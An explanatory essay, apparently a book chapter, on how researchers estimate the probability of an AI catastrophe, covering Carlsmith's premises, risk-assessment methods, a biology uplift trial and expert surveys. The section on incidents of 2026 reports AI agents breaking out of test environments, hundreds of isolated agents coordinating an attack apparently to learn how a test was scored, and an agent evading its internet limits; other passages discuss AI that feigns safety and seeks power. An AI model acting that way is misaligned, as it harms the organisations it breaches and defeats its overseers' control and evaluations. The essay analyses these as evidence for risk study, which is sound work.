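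*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no large trials to draw on either, so the gap between their evidence and the evidence about AI is one of degree. When people can't avoid a choice, they have to use whatever rough probabilities experts can give them. This is a fair point about choices, but the degree matters, because the Challenger engineers could name the part they feared would fail, a rubber seal, and had seen damage to such seals after earlier flights.

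### Asteroids and the burning sky

Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid catastrophe that nobody has ever witnessed, because impacts become rarer in a fairly regular way as their energy increases. Suppose, for illustration, that impacts of a certain energy happen once a year and that each tenfold increase in energy makes them eight times rarer. An impact a million times as energetic is six tenfold increases up, so it would happen about once in 8⁶, or roughly 262,000, years. To work out how large an impact would have to be to threaten everyone, researchers use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain.

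The extrapolation works because the same physics governs small rocks and large ones, and because an asteroid does not change course in response to what people do. A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that, unlike the chance of an asteroid strike, the danger from AI can't sensibly be estimated on the assumption that people do nothing, because people have to build AI, and the companies that do so work on keeping it under control as part of making a product that customers want. An estimate for AI therefore always includes a guess about how hard people will try to control it.

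The other case dates from 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the burning would spread around the planet. Hans Bethe and others compared the two rates, and Teller and two colleagues set out the full calculation in a Los Alamos report of 1946, a year after the first test. They found that at any temperature the air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, so the burning would stop. They also conceded that the argument was complicated, that parts of it lacked experimental support, and that more work was desirable.

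The report contains no probability. The well-known figure of "three in a million" comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, the head of the wartime laboratory in Chicago. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been higher than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe later denied that there had ever been such a probability, since the physicists had concluded that ignition was impossible. His version fits the surviving report better. Physicists can determine whether the air will burn by comparing two rates, but to get three in a million from that comparison, someone would have to judge how likely it was to be wrong.

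AI researchers can break the path to catastrophe into steps and judge each one separately. But they have no equivalent of the law that relates the energy of asteroid impacts to their frequency, or of the energy balance of hot nitrogen.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt of this kind is by Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. He estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Like Ord, he uses that term for some outcomes that people survive as well as for extinction, and he would include survival under machines that people could never again control.

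He divided the path into six premises. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply the probabilities together. The two columns on the right show illustrative figures for a more optimistic and a more pessimistic reader.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand what power would let them do | 65% | 50% | 80% |
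| 2. People have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 20% | 60% |
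| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | about 5% | about 0.7% | about 20% |

In his own case the sum is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

The 65% for the first premise comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invited readers to substitute theirs. He gave the second premise 80% because he expected planning to be useful for many tasks, and left 20% for a future in which companies get the same work from collections of narrow tools. He had the most trouble with the third. Developers who select systems for good behaviour do not directly control or understand the objectives those systems acquire. But he expected ordinary testing to catch many problems, and he thought a system would need a fairly specific set of motives to successfully pretend to be safe. The damage in the fourth premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane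 Katrina, and he expected smaller accidents to give warning before anything so large. He gave the fifth 40% because he thought people might recover control even after such a disaster. He admitted that he had not thought very much about the sixth.

All six numbers are judgements, not frequencies or outputs of a tested model, so their product is also a judgement, even though the multiplication is exact. Splitting the estimate into steps does make it easier to examine, because a reader who disagrees can say which step they reject.

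In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, but he did not revise his figures for the premises. If he had become certain of the first premise and changed nothing else, the total would have risen to only 7.9%. So he must have become more pessimistic about a later premise, or about disasters that bypass the six premises.

A reader in late 2026 could repeat the exercise treating the first two premises as certain, since companies now sell AI agents and compete to make them more capable. Multiplying the probabilities of the remaining four premises gives 9.9%. Hubinger's figure is close to this only by coincidence, because the two men were estimating different events over different periods.

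### Small disagreements, large differences

The optimist and the pessimist in the table differ by a factor of at most three on any premise, and neither holds views most people would call extreme, but their totals differ by a factor of about thirty. When Carlsmith tried low and high values of his own, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. He also reported that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

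His reviewers disagreed at least as much. Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to comment on a draft and, if they wished, give their own probabilities. The philosopher Christian Tarsney gave the six premises 55%, 80%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 80%, and arrived at 3.5%. Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, merged the premises into three, gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, and arrived at a minimum of about 77%.

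Soares's and Tarsney's overall estimates differ by a factor of about 22. Soares puts the chance that the systems will arrive at 85% and Tarsney puts it at 55%, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Nearly all the rest comes from their disagreement about whether developers can make such systems safe and whether people could stop an unsafe one.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also break the path to catastrophe into stages, but they decline to put a probability on extinction. They worry that people often treat evidence that an AI system can cause harm as support for the whole path, a mistake that is easy to spot once the stages are listed. Such evidence supports the first stage, but not the later ones in which everyone fails to intervene and no group of survivors recovers. They also reject the idea that multiplying one set of stage probabilities could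 cover every danger, since a war fought with obedient AI would follow a different path from a loss of control.

### Whether long chains push the answer down

Each step multiplies the estimate by a probability below one, so a forecaster can lower the estimate simply by adding steps. A commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* imagined someone adding trivial conditions such as "and the universe has not decayed in the meantime". A forecaster unwilling to give any condition more than 99% lowers the estimate by almost a tenth after adding ten of them, because 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90. Yudkowsky calls a related error the "multiple stage fallacy".

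People also find it hard to judge a premise as if the earlier ones were true. Suppose two events each have a 40% chance, and the second always follows the first. The chance of both is 40%, but someone who forgets the connection will multiply the two and get 16%. If Carlsmith's third premise holds, many systems look safe but are not. Someone who pictures today's world when judging the fourth premise will therefore underestimate its probability. Carlsmith lists this problem and also notes that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. For example, a careless government might release a dangerous system that nobody found attractive. For that reason, he regarded the 5% as a lower bound for catastrophes of this kind and would have added a percentage point or two.

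Soares objected that Carlsmith asks how many things must go wrong for humanity to lose control, when one can equally ask how many must go right for humanity to keep it. If survival requires five successes and each has a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance of all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That leaves a 41% chance of disaster, even though each success is likely. So a chain of probabilities can bias the estimate in either direction, depending on whether its author treats disaster or survival as the outcome that requires every step to happen.

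However, the fallacy does not show that chains of premises are wrong. Some events do require many things to happen, and a forecaster who guesses the overall probability in one step can overlook that. Carlsmith tried to test for the bias by reducing his argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This agreement is weak evidence against bias, because he already knew the first answer and had tried to make the versions agree.

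People also disagree about whether the risk or the safety needs justifying, and multiplying probabilities can't settle this. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* observed that a 5% risk implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and found that "an awful lot of confidence". Carlsmith had the opposite worry, because the scenario felt to him like one very specific way for the future to go, and most specific pictures of the future turn out to be wrong. People who see catastrophe as the normal result of building something smarter than themselves want reasons for the 95%, while people who see it as an exotic story want reasons for the 5%.

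### Treating each premise as a range

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates (2022) argued that the single number leaves out the most important information. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps much like Carlsmith's, assuming someone invents AI with general human abilities. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. But the answers for each step varied widely, so Bates had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six, and repeat this 5,000 times. Just over half the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or more.

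The results cluster at the low end because the draws are multiplied together, and one low draw reduces the product more than a high draw can raise it. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and a sixth draw of 100% leaves that unchanged. Bates concluded from this that the risk is probably low, with a smaller chance that it is terrifyingly high, and that finding out which would be very valuable. A government might sensibly prepare differently for a known 10% risk than for a small chance of a very high one.

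The headline figure of 1.6% is more doubtful. It is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low values a lot of weight. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 results was about 9.6%. If a fair coin decides whether the risk is 1% or 19%, catastrophe happens 10% of the time, which is the ordinary average, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 4.6%. Someone who sold bets at the lower figure would lose money. The distribution can still be informative, but it does not by itself lower the overall probability.

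The method also treats the steps as unrelated. Suppose one person gives each of six steps 20% and another gives each 95%. Their totals are almost zero and 74%, which average 37%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the average falls to 3.6%, mostly because it creates imaginary people who are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others, whereas real respondents tend to be one or the other. In the discussion that followed, Bates kept each respondent's answers together and found that the ordinary average rose from 9.6% to about 17%. Each draw in the simulation is also an opinion, so the spread shows how far 42 people disagree, which is at best a rough guide to how uncertain the world is.

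### When the argument itself may be wrong

Every calculation so far assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this can matter when a scientist announces that a disaster is extremely unlikely. If X is the disaster and A means that the scientist's argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

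The published figure is only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the argument holds. Suppose it is one in a billion, that one such argument in a thousand is seriously flawed, and that the chance of disaster is 1% if this one is. The case where the argument holds then adds about 10⁻⁹ to the total probability of disaster, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁵. The total is about ten thousand times the published figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues chose more cautious numbers, one in a thousand for both unknowns, which still give a total of about one in a million.

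A flaw rate of one in a thousand is probably too low for scientific work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the best ones. They also cite hospital studies that found errors in 1% to 2% of drug doses. They distinguish three kinds of failure. The calculation can be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric. The model can leave something out, or the underlying theory can be inadequate. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody in his day knew about radioactive heat.

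The clearest model failure happened at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had correctly concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954 its designers expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers were some of the best physicists in the world and knew that errors could be deadly, but before the test nobody could have told from their confidence that this calculation, unlike the one about the atmosphere, was wrong.

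Particle colliders provide a more recent test. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would produce a black hole disaster. Whatever the true risk, a person can't have that much confidence in an argument that humans wrote. Physicists had earlier put the risk that an American collider would create dangerous "strange matter" below two in a billion a year, in an argument of about thirty steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The argument did in fact contain a gap, which others found after the machine had been running for five years. It relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, though nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. (The corrected analysis gave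 an even lower risk.)

For AI, the formula most affects estimates from people who are confident of safety. Someone who says that extinction has a one in a million chance is also claiming that their argument is almost certainly right, and the arguments about AI are less secure than those about colliders. Doubt about the argument affects a high estimate less, and can move it either way. Suppose there is an even chance that Carlsmith's whole way of dividing the problem, which gives 5%, is mistaken. If the risk in that case is 1%, the total falls to 3%. If it is 20%, the total rises to 12.5%. The formula requires an estimate of the chance that the model is wrong, which no model can provide for itself. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point, and conclude that a forecaster who takes such errors seriously will always end up with a guess.

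### The defence of numbers for unique events

Even so, many forecasters would rather have the guess as a number. The essayist Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities to one-off events, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him. They don't object in principle to putting a probability on extinction, and Narayanan advises a panel that collects experts' forecasts about AI. But they object to governments using these estimates, because the people who make them have so little evidence to work with.

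The first argument for numbers is that words hide disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example, although they use it to show that people misread probabilities. Lina Khan, then the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the word for someone with a figure about a thousand times lower. People still interpreted the number differently, but without it nobody would have known that she and they meant such different things by "optimist". The gap between Tarsney and Soares would likewise have been hard to locate if both had written only that the risk was "serious". Because Carlsmith had stated his premises one by one, the forecasting company Good Judgment could later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, as he describes in *Superforecasting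 the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

Numbers also commit people to changing their minds in a particular way. Imagine that Anna puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and Ben puts it at 10%. Anna thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI system will black out a large part of the American power grid within five years, and would raise her estimate to 2% if it did. Ben thinks there is an 80% chance of such a blackout and would go up only to 10.5%, since he expects it anyway. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. So if five years pass without a blackout, Ben has to come down to 8%:

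0.8 × 10.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 10%.

Anna would barely change her estimate. Part of the two's dispute about the end of the world now depends on something they will both live to see. Someone who says only that AI is "dangerous" can claim that any outcome fits.

This has worked for other events with few precedents. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while many commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen. In that case the troops were visible, everyone agreed on what an invasion was, and the question had an answer within weeks. Anna and Ben could likewise check whether the blackout happened, but they couldn't check their estimates of catastrophe this way. Two people can update correctly on every blackout for decades and still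 give very different probabilities of catastrophe.

The defence is therefore a reply both to the objection that giving a number to a unique event is meaningless and to the view that refusing to give numbers avoids making a judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and one of their readers asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Their claim depends on a judgement about the same unprecedented future, but they give no figures that would let others examine it.

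The case for stating probabilities does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint, which is about accuracy. A number can be clear, consistent and open to revision and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and the case includes no evidence that forecasters estimate these probabilities well. The two sides are close on the remedy, though. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to publish the evidence and the process behind their figures, so that officials can decide whether the justification is good enough. Carlsmith did that over dozens of pages, and a reader can reject his 5% by rejecting a premise. Hubinger explained his fears but published no steps that would let a reader reconstruct his 10%.

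## Using tests, incidents and engineering risk assessment

Engineers who assess reactors and spacecraft divide a disaster into steps, as Carlsmith did, but they can often measure how frequently a step occurs. If researchers could measure this for some of the steps towards an AI catastrophe, a warning such as Hubinger's would rest partly on evidence that others could check.

Risk scientists use the word "risk" more broadly than Knight did. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, define it as uncertainty about an activity's consequences and their severity for something people value. The uncertainty matters even in everyday uses of AI. Suppose a hiring tool counts as unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most favoured group. Two tools that average 85% look equally fair, but the one with more variable results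 will fall below 80% more often. Wilson and colleagues reviewed published tests of hiring tools and found that three quarters of the results had no estimate of variability. Researchers therefore often leave out the uncertainty, even where they could count the failures.

### How engineers build a risk figure

An engineer starts with a hazard, a source of possible harm such as the heat that a nuclear reactor goes on producing after it shuts down. She then traces the chain of events through which the hazard could hurt someone. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant loses outside power once every ten years, that its backup generators fail to start one time in a hundred, and that the crew then fails to restore cooling one time in ten. The yearly chance of an accident by this route is

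0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. If the accident would cost $20 billion, the expected loss is $2 million a year. The engineer repeats this for the other routes to an accident and adds up the results.

Engineers can give a well-founded figure for an accident that has never happened without watching a nuclear plant for 10,000 years. They can work from the failure rates of its parts, such as backup generators, which people have started many thousands of times. The method is weakest where two safeguards can fail for the same reason. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded the backup generators. Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were unrelated would have given far too low a figure for the chance of losing both.

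Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to apply this method to AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, and they identify two main obstacles. First, a neural network has no equivalent of a power grid's generators, lines and breakers, which have known failure rates and can be tested one by one. Second, an AI system can find new ways to fail, including ways around its safeguards. They compare the task to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

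In their version, an assessor works through a list of the system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, the access it has and the parts of society it could affect. For each entry she asks what could go wrong if that one feature became as strong as it plausibly could. She writes down a chain of events that ends in harm and estimates every link. For deliberate misuse, a simple chain is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

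Test results can help in assessing some of these links. If testers who attack a model get past one of its safety filters in 30% of attempts, the assessor can use that as evidence about whether a criminal would get past it too. But she has to judge how closely the test resembles a real attack, and she can't learn from any test how many criminals will try.

Wisakanto and colleagues think that exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise, so they have assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands and one of six severity bands. The top likelihood band runs from one in ten to certainty, so it would include both Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Yampolskiy's 99.99%. The top severity band starts at 500 million deaths, so it would include both human extinction and a disaster that more than nine in ten people survived. The bands can separate serious dangers from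 trivial ones, but they are too wide to settle disagreements among people who all think AI is very dangerous.

If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they keep the highest well-justified estimate. The final summary also shows the highest risk level among all the scenarios. Using the highest level keeps an average from obscuring a severe danger, but it also means the result can only rise as assessors think of more scenarios. Readers should therefore treat it as a reason to look for safeguards, not as the probability of a catastrophe.

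When Wisakanto and colleagues published the method, they had a spreadsheet in early user testing and planned to do case studies. They acknowledge that the estimates rely heavily on expert judgement, that they are hard to check for unprecedented events, and that a second team might not reproduce them exactly. The engineering format is valuable because it requires assessors to write down their assumptions, but it can't supply failure rates that nobody has measured.

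### Nine models of cyber attack

Cyber attacks are a better subject for this approach, because they happen all the time and cost money that people can count. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the research organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack. These ranged from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, the expected damage is

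damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose that 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by half, the expected damage would rise to about $51 million, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1. Modest help from AI at every stage can therefore lead to a large increase in harm.

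Murray and colleagues first estimated the damage without AI, using case studies and figures from police, government agencies and security companies. These data are patchy because attackers rarely report failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. One specialist reviewed each of the nine starting models.

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers used two standard sets of test problems for AI systems. They asked cybersecurity experts how much each factor would rise if attackers had an AI that could solve a given problem. They relied on experts because no data connect scores on these tests with the number of successful attacks. Of the 43 experts they approached, nine agreed to take part. The full exercise required 50 estimates from each expert for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in two rounds with a discussion in between.

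This was too slow to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts. One human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. Historical data therefore shaped the starting point, but every estimate of what AI changes was a judgement, made by simulated experts in eight of the nine scenarios.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. Fraudulent emails showed the largest increase. Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' stated reason was that clumsy AI tools might slow down skilled attackers, which is possible. But part of the fall comes from the method, because the simulated experts' ranges were narrower than those in the starting models,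 and this lowered the averages.

Both kinds of expert assessed the ransomware scenario for small companies, so their estimates can be compared directly. They gave similar chances of success for each stage of an attack, differing by no more than 6% on average. They disagreed much more about how many attackers there would be, how often they would try and how much damage they would do, all of which depend on the behaviour of attackers and victims as well as on the AI's skill. As a result of these disagreements, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total damage, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published them so that experts could see where they disagree, as they can in this comparison.

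Extending these models to human extinction would be a mistake. The researchers favoured attacks that had been common in the past, measured harm only in dollars and left out new defences. They also asked experts about average losses, which poorly reflect the risk of a rare disaster far larger than all the others, and they note that an entirely new kind of threat would need a different approach.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) likewise argues that early estimates of the risk of loss of control must rely heavily on experts, because such an event has no precedent. It cites the American nuclear regulator, which also consults experts about the risks of power plants. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because nuclear experts fill gaps in a model that contains many measured failure rates, whereas experts on loss of control would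 have to supply nearly the whole model.

### One measured link

Researchers can sometimes replace an expert's guess with an experiment. Many people worry that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, and the best models already outperform experts on written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners in a real laboratory.

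In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. Most were undergraduates, and all had little laboratory experience. One group of 76 could search the internet and watch videos but couldn't use chatbots. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no lessons in technique. The judges did not know who had used AI.

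The trial mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Even if ten people with AI had finished instead of four, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that big about one time in seven. With only nine successes, the trial could rule out a very large effect on completion of the core tasks but not a moderate one.

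Some results suggested that AI had a moderate effect. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 stages, the AI group had the higher success rate in 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned, they pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from cutting the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it. For completing all three core tasks, the same model gave an estimate of 1.3.

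The chatbots often named the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. People who used AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Neither high test scores nor the impressions of people who had not used the tools were a good guide to results in the lab, which is a reason for caution about links that experts estimate from test scores alone.

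The result applies to models from mid-2025, and companies have released much more capable ones since. A trial with current models might find fewer wrong sequences and a larger effect. The trial also covers only the laboratory work. It did not measure how many people would want to make a dangerous virus, whether they could get the materials, or how far a disease would spread. If the number of people who would try is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, so is the final risk estimate, however precisely researchers measure the laboratory work. The trial has almost no bearing on Hubinger's main fear, superintelligent systems that act on their own.

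### The incidents of 2026 as evidence

That fear concerns what agents do without being asked, and incidents in the summer of 2026 provided some evidence about it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their security skills. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In METR's assessment, their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that had been set up incorrectly.

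People who fear loss of control can argue that this looks like the instrumental behaviour Bengio and his colleagues describe. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but they did so to get information that was useful for their goal. Sceptics can reply that companies had asked agents to practise hacking in badly sealed test environments, and that some of the hacking spread beyond them. On that reading, the incidents show security faults, which engineers know how to find and repair.

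The sceptics' reading explains why the breaches happened in security tests better than it explains why hundreds of agents that should have been isolated ended up working together. If ordinary faults caused the incidents, there should be fewer as companies fix those faults, even while agents grow more capable. If the cause is how companies train agents, new incidents should keep appearing in forms that the last repair did not cover. On 20 September, OpenAI reported another incident, in which an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. One recurrence within about two months fits either reading, since repairs take time, but a long series would be hard for the sceptics to explain.

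Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, shows how far such incidents should move an estimate of catastrophe. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(incidents, if the danger is real) / P(incidents, if it is not).

Suppose two readers agree that incidents like these are twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The incidents then double each reader's odds that the danger is real. A reader who began at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) moves to about 2% (2 to 99), and one who began at 10% (1 to 9) moves to about 18% (2 to 9). The second reader's estimate is still about nine times the first's, almost entirely because of what they believed before the summer.

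In practice, people also disagree about the ratio. If the first reader sees ordinary security faults, she might say that the incidents were only 1.1 times as likely in a dangerous world, and end with an estimate of 1.1%. If the second sees the start of a loss of control, he might say they were five times as likely, and end with 36%. The gap between their estimates would then have grown from tenfold to more than thirtyfold, even though both had read the same reports.

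Readers can also easily count the same evidence more than once. If ten unrelated incidents each doubled the odds, they would raise a reader's probability estimate from 1% to 91%. But 700 copies of similar agents in one faulty test provide much less evidence than 700 independent incidents would, because whatever led one copy to attack probably led the others to attack too. Anthropic's three breaches may not be independent evidence either, if they arose from similar mistakes in the tests.

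The ratio also depends on what "the danger" means. The incidents are fairly strong evidence that current agents sometimes ignore the limits set for them, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone within ten years, which requires many further failures. They may even reduce that risk by giving companies a warning, as Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to do and as OpenAI's pause in training suggests. A reader could reasonably conclude both that agents are more dangerous than she had thought and that a catastrophe is slightly less likely.

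Judging how readily agents misbehave requires knowing how often they had the chance and didn't. Three breaches in a thousand tests would be alarming, while three in ten million might not be. The developers have those records, but they also have commercial reasons to prefer the reassuring interpretation, or sometimes the alarming one if it makes their product look powerful. Outside investigators are more independent, but they usually see only what a company shows them. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that poor incentives could seriously distort an assessment and that restricted access to a system limits the assessment's quality.

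A sensible arrangement would be for developers to publish the counts and outsiders to judge what they imply. Before any incident occurs, the outsiders could also write down how much each kind would change their estimate. This would make it harder for anyone to decide afterwards that the latest breach proved what they already believed.

### Official ratings and thresholds

Companies and governments mostly avoid giving a probability of catastrophe. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the safety report a company publishes with a new model) uses verbal ratings such as "low". Words avoid false precision but can hide large disagreements, as "optimist" did when Lina Khan used it.

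A low rating doesn't contradict Hubinger's estimate, since a system card assesses one model and he was mostly worried about future systems. Low risks can also add up, even without superintelligence. If companies released 50 models in a decade and each independently carried a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, which most people would probably call low, the total chance would be 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5%. A reader therefore can't infer the total risk of AI development from a series of reassuring system cards.

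Developers also use capability thresholds. A company might decide that if a model can give a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon, it will not release the model without stronger safeguards. People can test for a capability today, but not for the probability of a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues object that a company that measures only capability can't work out how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough. In the biology trial, for example, models that did better than experts on written tests made no clear difference to how many beginners completed the core tasks.

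A threshold also covers only what an AI system can do. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest looking at the gap between those capabilities and the ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, limit and interrupt the system. A weaker model that nobody is watching may be more dangerous than a capable one under strong control. They concede that neither side of the gap has an agreed unit of measurement, so nobody can yet calculate it.

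The European Union goes further than most authorities in asking for risk estimates. Under its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers that sign the safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of several large-scale risks, including loss of control. They may express these estimates as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". They must then compare the risk with levels they define themselves, mainly in terms of capabilities. A company can therefore meet the duty to estimate a probability without publishing a percentage.

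The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes the resulting difficulty for governments as an "evidence dilemma". They may lock in rules that prove useless or harmful if they act early, but AI may cause harm before they act if they wait for firm evidence. How much they would learn by waiting depends on the question. Researchers could repeat the biology trial with current models in about eight weeks of laboratory work, and developers could publish their counts of agent incidents every month. Evidence on whether people could keep control of a superintelligent system is much harder to get in advance, because no such system exists to test.

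## Reading expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Nobody can yet test a superintelligent system, but researchers can ask many informed people what they expect from one. In one survey, half of the AI researchers who answered gave a chance of catastrophe of at least 10%, which makes Hubinger's "more than 10%" look less like one man's hunch. But other groups, asked about what sounds like the same danger, have given typical answers ranging from 0.38% to 70%.

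| Group | Event | By when | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | No date | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard book talk, March 2026 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | No date | 50% before the talk, 70% after |
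| AI experts in a tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts on a panel, 2026 | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 5% |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | 2100 | 2.4% |

The estimates vary partly because they cover different events and dates. The rest of the variation comes from whom the organisers asked, who answered, how the question was worded, and how the organisers combined the answers.

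### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, has surveyed researchers in the field four times since 2016. Almost all of the 2023 questions repeated those of earlier rounds, so readers can compare answers across rounds (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 researchers who took part in the 2023 round.

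One question asked how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median estimate, which is the middle one when all are ranked, was 5%. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Felton (2024) described the survey for general readers in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* and wrongly called the 5% a mean, though it is less than a third of the actual mean.

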